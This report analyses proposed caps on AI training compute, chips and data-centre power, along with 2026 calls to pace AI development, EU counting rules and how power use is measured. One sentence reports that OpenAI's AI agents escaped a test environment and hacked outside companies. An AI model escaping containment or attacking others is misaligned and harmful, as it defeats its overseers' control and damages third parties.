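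The most detailed proposals come from people who want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They favour an international agreement because a national ceiling would hold back only one country's developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, it says another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

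### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that ASI could cause human extinction, would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and officials would monitor them. Smaller runs would not need approval or monitoring.

The ban is strict enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again from scratch. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that these models took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, respectively. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time an agreement takes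 effect than it would be today.

A separate rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and medium-sized companies as well as AI laboratories. Governments would find existing chips through mandatory reporting, police work and intelligence, and move them to monitored facilities, where the chips could keep running existing models.

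The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the parties can change the rules quickly. The limits would apply worldwide. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that did not join, and could escalate to disrupting a project working towards artificial superintelligence.

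The limits would remain until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. One possible condition for lifting them is that a research field has a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is probably its most contentious part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers to enforce such limits, so they would rather restrict the research, which they believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the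 skills to do.

### A ceiling a thousand times higher

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but he would allow much larger training runs. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. A site with a million H100-equivalents could pass the training limit in about two weeks at 8-bit precision, so the limit would restrict almost no one except the companies with the largest sites. It is a thousand times higher than the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which shows how little anyone knows about how much compute is dangerous.

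Aguirre's plan starts with a pause in the United States. Next, the United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Chip holders would keep their chips but would have to report how much AI computation they perform to a national agency and to the international one. Later, the hardware would send these reports. Countries that joined would get technical support, while those that stayed out would face export controls on high-end hardware.

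The agency would agree on the limits with member countries, and the limits would then have the force of law in those countries. *Keep the Future Human* would let the agency lower them if better algorithms made a given amount of compute more dangerous, whereas Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such algorithms.

### Limits built into the hardware

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, focus less on where to set a compute limit than on how to make it physically hard to exceed. Most of them are independent researchers, and one works for the campaign group PauseAI. They note that regulatory proposals often call for closer scrutiny above 10^25 FLOP for a training run or 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster. They prefer a compute limit to tests of dangerous capabilities because tests cannot catch unknown ways for a model to fail,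 and because a limit applies before the model exists.

An expert panel would revise the limit regularly. The panel could track how much compute models need to reach a given score on a broad set of tests. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now took a third of that, the panel could cut the limit by two-thirds. The tests would not have to detect every danger, because they would only help to set the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues still want a substantial safety margin.

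The simplest of the proposed technical measures is an offline licence, which lets a chip perform a fixed number of operations before it shuts down or slows severely. The owner then needs a new licence from a regulator or treaty body, which the chip can receive without an internet connection. One H100 at 40% utilisation would use up a licence for 10^21 FLOP in about a month. But a thousand chips with such licences could together complete a 10^24 FLOP training run, so the issuer has to know how many chips each developer holds and what they are working on.

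A more secure version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that supervises it. The processor would attach a receipt to each result, recording how much computation went into it, and pass both to the next chip. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model, even if the developer had trained it in stages. Without such a record, a developer could split a banned run into several legal ones, each starting from the model the last one produced.

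Regulators could also limit the networking between chips. Chips that train a model together normally have to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection leaves them waiting. A regulator could let small groups of chips communicate at full speed but require slow cables between the groups, or require manufacturers to restrict how many chips can connect. New training methods are making these limits less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got comparable performance. They conclude that networking limits are useful only alongside a limit on total computation.

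Firmware updates could add licensing to chips already in use, perhaps within a year, but a well-funded owner might be able to remove the updates. Supervising processors would need several years of research, followed by new chips or physical changes to old ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also let governments limit chip production, which would restrict the total stock of chips as well as their use.

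### The limits in H100s and days

The table converts the figures into H100s, assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Using 8-bit numbers would halve the number of chips or the time needed.

| Limit | Source | What happens above it | H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in training | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 4 for 90 days | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP in training | Scher and colleagues | Ban | 320 for 90 days | 7 hours |
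| 10^25 FLOP in training | Cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues | Closer scrutiny | 3,200 for 90 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP in training | *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | 320,000 for 90 days | 9½ months |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Scher and colleagues | Chips must be in a monitored facility | 16 | – |
| 10^20 FLOP/s of cluster capacity | Cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues | Closer scrutiny | 100,000 at peak speed | – |
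| 10^20 FLOP/s in running a model | *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | 250,000 at 40% utilisation | – |

The last two limits use the same figure, but the number of chips they allow differs by a factor of 2.5. Cluster capacity normally means peak speed, while a limit on running a model could refer to either peak speed or the work the chips actually do, so a treaty would have to specify which.

### Why a training limit also needs a limit on chips

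A ban on large training runs is not enough on its own, as the table shows. A company with 100,000 H100s could break the 10^24 limit overnight, before an inspector had any reason to visit. With sixteen H100s, reaching the limit would take about five years. Limiting the size of unmonitored clusters therefore gives inspectors time to find a violation.

The 16-chip rule is less effective at enforcing the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, above which developers must seek approval. A developer could break the law by passing that limit without approval, which would take 18 days on an unmonitored 16-chip cluster. To make the limit as hard to break as the ban, the rule would have to cover single chips.

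A more serious weakness is that developers could split a cluster across sites. A hundred groups of 16 H100s in different buildings would each comply with the hardware rule. If they worked together over the internet, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days at full speed, or in about five weeks at half speed. The chips would cost about $50 million, which many companies and governments could afford. Advances in distributed training, which weaken networking limits, therefore also weaken limits on cluster size unless regulators know who has bought the chips.

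Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, in reply to the objection that new production will soon dwarf today's stock. If the search missed 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and one owner assembled those 200,000 chips, the owner could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours. The same chips would need almost five months to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A higher ceiling is therefore easier to verify, but it allows more dangerous models.

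### Why a limit on running speed is different

A training limit caps the total computation used to develop a model. An inference limit caps the rate of computation for as long as anyone uses the model, so it would cover models that already exist, including stolen ones, and models that improve their answers by computing for longer.

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on running an AI model would be much stricter if it applied to all of an operator's copies together than if it applied to each copy separately. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly two FLOP for each parameter in use, so a model that uses a trillion parameters could produce 50 million tokens a second under the cap. That is enough for a million copies running at 50 tokens a second each. A cap on each copy would therefore hardly restrict such a model, while a cap on the total would restrict the most popular services and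 limit how many AI agents could work together on one task.

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not limit how fast models can run, because controlling inference would be more invasive. Scher and colleagues accept that this works only if the training ban comes early enough. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well.

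### What the calls of 2026 ask for

In 2026, people in the AI industry began to call for slower development, but mostly without proposing limits on compute. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The employees warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

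The employees asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, specifies no limit on compute and does not mention chips or data centres. The tools could include a training ceiling, but could equally be shared safety tests or agreed release dates. That breadth may have made the statement easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse.

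In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposes that companies give independent evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. His summary of these steps includes no limits in FLOP, chips or megawatts. He writes that pacing does not mean halting training, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He does support restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI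 development*.

Amodei gave more detail on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines federal legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build their own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, and safety conditions it would have to meet before going further. The wait would apply to automated research, which a training ceiling does not cover, and would be much milder than the research restrictions in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft.

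Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright.

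A limit on FLOP is easier to apply than a limit on intelligence, though intelligence seems more closely related to the danger. A developer can estimate the FLOP in a training run before it starts, but nobody can measure the model's intelligence until at least part of the training is done. By then the developer has spent money on the run and has a strong reason to dispute the result.

Other critics object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A fixed ceiling would constrain Anthropic along with everyone else, but the leading company would have the best existing model to sell while the ceiling lasted.

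Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues suggest defining in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If companies passed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would redirect compute without reducing it. They worry that a public backlash could otherwise lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on data centres.

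### Would states accept a ceiling?

Governments are a long way from an agreement. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he does not want the United States to lose its lead over China, and that he has said "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That reaction is understandable, because Amodei combined his call for cooperation with tighter controls on chips for China.

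In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline does not limit anything, but Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to grow out of measures like it. They acknowledge that there is no political will for a ceiling yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. It is unclear whether the two countries have discussed limits on compute in their talks since October.

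Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this appears to be an objection to the United States stopping alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone who matters. If the United States and a rival both observed a ceiling and could verify each other's compliance, neither would gain from the other's restraint. Amodei's other objections, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would still apply.

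A ceiling would affect countries unequally. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, companies could keep running models already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, but nobody could train new ones of that size. Most of the largest models and about three-quarters of the world's AI hardware are American, so China and other countries could see the agreement as a way to make them permanent customers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides five recognised nuclear powers from everyone else, and states without nuclear weapons have complained about this for decades. American officials would have the opposite complaint, because Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would give up the US technological lead. Aguirre's higher ceiling would let other countries catch up to 10^27 FLOP, which might make it more acceptable to them but less acceptable to the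 United States.

States would also worry that a rival might leave the agreement suddenly. A country that withdrew with a million working H100-equivalents could pass 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and 10^27 in about a month, so other governments would have only weeks to agree on a response. Scher and colleagues considered an agreement that would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for ASI. They rejected this option so that existing models could still be used, and rely instead on inspections and a quick response.

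### Who would control the ceiling?

The more effective a ceiling is, the more power it gives to whoever enforces it. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, two governments would initially decide how much compute the world could use for training. They would also monitor researchers and pressure countries that had not joined. Offline licences could be abused even more directly, because a government that controlled them could shut down a rival's data centres by refusing renewal.

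Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the agreement, but argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company builds an ASI that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply if ASI is likely to arrive soon. If ASI is decades away, or present methods can't produce it, the agreement would create a large surveillance system to prevent something that was not about to happen.

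The design of the system could reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Al Ramiah and colleagues would publish the designs of the supervising processors so that every party could inspect them. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve before anyone can decrypt a trained model for release. The same arrangement for chip licences would stop one government from shutting down another's hardware on its own. But if every party had to approve each renewal, any one could shut down everyone's chips by withholding consent. Requiring a majority instead would avoid both problems, but only with more than two members, since a majority in a council of just the United States and China would have to include both.

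## Measuring compute and power

Caps of 50 MW, 10% of the world's chips or 10^24 FLOP all require someone to measure the quantity being limited. Even for data centres and training runs that companies declare or outsiders can see, how accurate the measurement can be depends mostly on which quantity the law uses. (The section on verification and enforcement covers undeclared ones.) A meter records electricity continuously, whereas developers normally have to calculate a training run's compute from other records.

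### Two ways to count a training run

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes the two methods regulators now use, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware.

Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Training also works backwards through the model to adjust the parameters, which costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter for each token:

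*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The hardware method uses the formula from the first section, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the time in seconds.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, for readers to estimate its training compute by both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta also reported 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours and a utilisation of 38% to 43%.

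| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| From the hardware, 40% utilisation | 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| From the hardware, 50% utilisation | The same, with 0.5 | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

At 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives a 16% higher result. Interruptions probably explain most of the gap, because Meta's utilisation figures describe the cluster while it was working, and the company said only that it was training effectively more than 90% of the time. Subtracting 10% lowers the hardware estimate to 4.0 × 10^25. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the Austrian regulator RTR also puts the model at about 3.8 × 10^25. This is weak corroboration, because RTR may well have used the same formula and the same figures from Meta.

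Utilisation is the least reliable input, and few developers publish it. Assuming 50% utilisation instead of using Meta's figure would give an estimate 45% above the model-based result. Epoch AI's study of what drove the growth of training compute had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

The assumed utilisation can decide whether a model falls above or below a legal threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose. One of their worked examples is an image generator whose training took 200,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Its training compute comes to just over 10^23 FLOP at an assumed 50% utilisation, but at 40% it would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

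### What the simple formula misses

The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only the active parameters and 6.0 × 10^25 if it counts all of them, which is well over the EU's threshold of 10^25. The regulator therefore needs to know the number of active parameters, which companies with closed models rarely disclose.

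Number formats cause a similar problem for the hardware method. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, on chips with the same peak speeds as the H100. Its pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP using the 16-bit peak and 7.6 × 10^24 using the 8-bit peak. The 16-bit figure is much closer to the model-based estimate, which suggests that DeepSeek achieved well under 40% of the 8-bit peak. When a developer does not disclose its format, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one, and a wrong assumption can double or halve the estimate.

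Long inputs also take more compute per token, because a model compares each token with those before it. The simple formula leaves out these comparisons. They hardly matter for short inputs, but in a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B (16,384 numbers for each token in each layer), they would add about two-thirds to the compute per token with inputs of 131,072 tokens. The Commission's guidelines understate the problem. A footnote says that the formula holds if the model has significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of input tokens, which every modern language model does. The research it cites, by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares the input length with the model's width, which is far smaller than its number of parameters. Where the formula fails, an engineer can add up the operations layer by layer, and Epoch AI has published the number of operations for each common type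 of layer.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the good ones. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best quarter. Writing the attempts takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the training takes 1.5 × 10^24. Someone who applied the formula only to the training tokens would count 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP out of a total of 3.5 × 10^24. The hardware method is also harder to apply here, because chips usually achieve a much lower share of their peak speed when they generate text than when they train on it.

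Developers also use compute outside the final training run. A developer may use one model to write training data for another (synthetic data), or abandon several runs before one succeeds. Sevilla and colleagues note that published figures commonly cover only the final version of a system. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work, not to the final training of the models it released. The law has to specify whether any of this counts toward the total, because more accurate measurement cannot settle that question.

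### The European Commission's counting rules

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission explained in July 2025 how to count this compute. Developers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Activity | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
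|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model that this one learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
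| Training separate models that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 samples counts toward the total. By the same logic, discarded attempts in reinforcement learning should count too, though the guidelines do not mention them by name.

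Two of the exclusions could become loopholes. A developer could take synthetic data out of its total by publishing it, though competitors could then use it too. Distillation is a larger gap. If a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a parent model and 5 × 10^24 on a smaller one that imitates it, the smaller one stays below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from the larger run. A cap would narrow this gap, because training the parent would itself be illegal. But developers could still distil models trained before the cap for as long as anyone kept them.

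Every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of its numbers. This makes the total easy to define, but a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can approach the threshold up to twice as fast on the same chips. US export rules instead use total processing performance, which gives an H100 the same score in both formats. The AI Act also refers to floating-point operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that it refer to "operations" instead, so that its wording does not depend on one type of arithmetic. Otherwise, a developer that trained a model with whole-number arithmetic could argue that it had performed no floating-point operations.

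Developers must make their first estimate before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. They report the figure to two significant digits and describe how they reached it. They may use either method, or another one, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

That margin is reasonable for a threshold that triggers safety duties, but it would be more awkward for a cap. A developer could honestly report 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 10^25, so a regulator that wanted to be sure no run exceeded 10^25 would have to stop developers whose estimates reached about three-quarters of that limit.

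The guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the legal provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take a thousand H100s a year. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The Commission admits that few modifications are currently this large.

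A relative rule can leave no one responsible for a model's total compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and a second, unconnected company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company never crossed the threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute. If the same company had done both, it would have had to notify the Commission, because further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model. The guidelines call the rule indicative, so the Commission could treat such a case differently. A cap would be safer if it counted all the compute in a model's history, whoever supplied it.

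The Commission does not appear to have revised these rules since. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended several parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but a detailed summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss mentions no change to how developers count compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

This system relies on figures from developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check reported training compute. Outsiders can calculate the training compute for Llama or DeepSeek-V3 because the developers published the inputs. For most leading closed models, estimates depend on guesses about size, data or hardware.

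### Four meanings of a megawatt

A data centre has several different power figures, all given in megawatts. Contracted power is the most the grid operator has agreed to supply. Nameplate capacity is what the site's electrical and cooling equipment is rated to support. Installed IT power is the rated demand of the servers in the racks. Used power is what the meter records.

A site in the middle of construction might look like this:

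| Measure | Example | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted power | 100 MW | The developer reserved enough for the finished site |
| Nameplate capacity | 80 MW | Four of five halls are complete |
| Installed IT power | 40 MW | The operator has filled some of the racks |
| Used power, average | 35 MW | Servers average 28 MW, and cooling and losses add a quarter |

A newspaper could accurately describe this as a 100 MW data centre, though it uses about a third of that. Such gaps are common. In its 2024 report on US data centres, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumed that they use half their capacity on average. AI sites probably use more, but even heavily loaded servers draw less than their rated power. Latif and colleagues (2024) measured a peak of about 8.4 kW on an eight-chip H100 server during training, 18% below its rating of 10.2 kW.

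The measure of power a law uses can matter more than the number it sets. A 50 MW cap on used power would let the example site increase its use by more than 40%, while the same cap on contracted or nameplate power would already put the site in breach. New York's moratorium avoids some of the ambiguity by covering sites that use or could use 50 MW. Potential use is the safer basis for a limit meant to restrain AI, because an operator can turn spare capacity into computing as soon as the chips arrive, but it also restricts capacity that may never power any chips.

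### Estimating a site's power from outside

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment roughly indicates how much power a site can use. To make its estimates, Epoch AI finds a site through news reports, permits or satellite images, then identifies the type of cooling and counts the units outside the buildings or on the roofs. It can look up a unit's capacity if it knows the exact model, and otherwise estimates the capacity from the number and size of the fans and the area the unit covers.

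Analysts compare their estimate of a facility's power with other evidence. Air-quality permits often list the backup generators, which a developer usually buys in proportion to the load they must support. Images also show substations, and companies announce capacities and chip purchases. Analysts then divide the facility's power by an assumed power usage effectiveness (PUE) and by the power per chip to estimate the number of chips.

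Epoch AI has said that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its fan-based estimate, so a site that appears to have 50 MW of cooling could have between 25 and 100 MW. Permits and company statements can narrow this range considerably, but they can also mislead, because a company may install spare coolers and generators in case some fail, and its announcements tend to describe the finished project. The assumed PUE adds a smaller error. Using 1.4 when the true value is 1.2 would understate the computers' power by a seventh.

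This is accurate enough to find the world's largest sites and follow their construction, since a 1,000 MW site would stand out even if the estimate were wrong by half. It cannot show whether a site is just above or just below a legal limit. A finished building with its coolers in place may also not have its chips yet.

### What operators report to governments

Operators know their own power use much better than any satellite analyst, so a government can require them to report it. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual reports from data centres whose installed IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024, *AI, Climate, and Regulation*). That threshold is low enough to cover fairly small AI clusters. About 345 H100s need 500 kW of IT power, and running them for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform just over 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in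 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Germany lowered the threshold to 300 kW, or roughly 200 H100s.

The reports cover energy consumption, power utilisation, temperature settings, water, waste heat and renewable energy. They do not have to include the number or type of chips. The European Commission publishes only aggregate indicators calculated from the reports, so outsiders cannot use the database to check a particular site.

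The Commission's first technical assessment, published in 2025, found that only about 36% of the data centres expected to report had done so, and the analysts had to set aside implausible entries. If the missing sites differ from those that reported, which seems likely, averages from the database will be misleading. An energy cap based on the database would start from a total that omits most sites.

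Even accurate reports may not be comparable, because operators can measure their computers' energy at different points. They should measure it at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that bridges short outages. If there isn't one, they can measure at the units that distribute power to the racks, or at another point they specify. Electricity is lost between these points, so a meter further upstream records more energy for the same computing and makes the power usage effectiveness (PUE) look better. Ebert and colleagues recommend measuring the combined consumption of the servers themselves, which would remove most of this difference.

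The United States knows less about its data centres, although it has far more of them. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistics agency for energy, collects data from utilities on electricity sales to residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers. Data centres have no separate category, so most of their electricity use is counted as commercial, along with that of shops and offices. The EIA also collects data on power plants of 1 MW or more, but only if the plant or its site has a grid connection. It could therefore miss the off-grid gas plants that some developers are building to avoid the queue for a connection.

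National estimates of data centre electricity use in the United States come from models. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated from equipment shipments and assumptions about their use that data centres consumed 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Ireland instead adds up meter readings.

In January 2024 the EIA used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners, whose sites resemble data centres, to report their electricity use. A trade group and a mining company sued, and the agency agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centres in a few regions. A federal cap would need a permanent, compulsory version of these surveys with penalties, and the miners' lawsuit suggests that Congress should authorise it explicitly.

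### Easy measures and meaningful ones

No single quantity is both easy to measure and closely related to what AI systems can do.

| Quantity | Ease of measurement | Closeness to AI capability | Main reason for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | 1st | 3rd | Chips differ in efficiency, and the meter does not show what they are doing |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 2nd | 2nd | Inspectors need inventories, and chips may be idle or doing other work |
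| Training FLOP | 3rd | 1st | Only the developer has the records, and methods of training keep improving |

The two orders are exactly opposite. Megawatts are the easiest to measure because utilities already meter them for billing, and neither the utility nor an inspector needs to understand AI. But by the first section's calculations, 50 MW can yield from 0.8 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, depending on the chips, the cooling and the number format. The range is wider still if nobody knows how long the chips worked on one model.

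Counting chips removes the uncertainty about efficiency if the inventory identifies each chip's type. Operators keep such an inventory for accounting and insurance. Inspectors can check it on site, but outsiders can only estimate it, and even the total number of Google's own chips is uncertain by almost 20% in either direction. A chip count also measures only how much computing is possible, not how much went into any one model.

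Training FLOP are a measure of the model itself. With similar methods and data, models trained on more compute generally perform better, which is why Sevilla and colleagues want developers to report it. This relationship has weakened, however. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways developers can now gain capability after training. A model can use more computation on each answer, for example by trying a problem many times. Software around the model can supply tools and memory, so it works as an agent. Developers can also compress capabilities into small models that run on consumer hardware.

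Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model computes for longer when it answers. These figures are illustrative, and the saving surely differs between tasks. Extra computation helps most where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. But if the saving were anywhere near a factor of 100, it would far exceed the 30% error that the European Commission allows in estimates of training compute. More precise estimates would then add little, and the regulator would do better to measure inference as well. The training thresholds that Ansari reviews place no obligations on inference.

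A regulator can still check one measure against another, as Sastry and colleagues propose. Suppose a developer with a 50 MW site full of H100s declares a single run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. The site could have performed about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the declared run is possible but accounts for only 9% of the site's capacity. If the declared figure were 10^27 FLOP, the regulator would know that the developer had used another site or made a mistake. The regulator can use power data to identify an impossible claim in this way, but not to establish what the other 91% of the capacity was used for.

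### Separating AI from other computing

The electricity meter records the total for the building, so it does not show whether the remaining capacity answered customers' questions, ranked advertisements, simulated the weather or stood partly idle. Counting the AI chips would not show what they were used for either, because the same chip can train a language model in the morning and run a physics simulation in the afternoon.

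In a rented data centre, information about power and computing use may be split among several companies. The landlord knows how much electricity each tenant uses. A cloud company that rents the space knows which customers have reserved its chips and for how long, but not necessarily what they run on them. German law requires data centre operators to tell customers each year how much energy is attributable to them, according to Ebert and colleagues. A regulator could collect the same figures to work out how much of a site's energy each tenant uses, but could not tell from them what the energy was used for.

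Patterns in a data centre's power use can help show whether it is training a model or serving customers. Chips in a large training run calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, and Meta reported that training Llama 3 could make a data centre's demand jump instantly by tens of megawatts. Customer traffic tends to rise and fall with the time of day. But sudden swings in power can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so operators smooth them out with batteries or by having the chips run meaningless calculations during the pauses. These measures would also hide a training run, whether or not the operator intended it.

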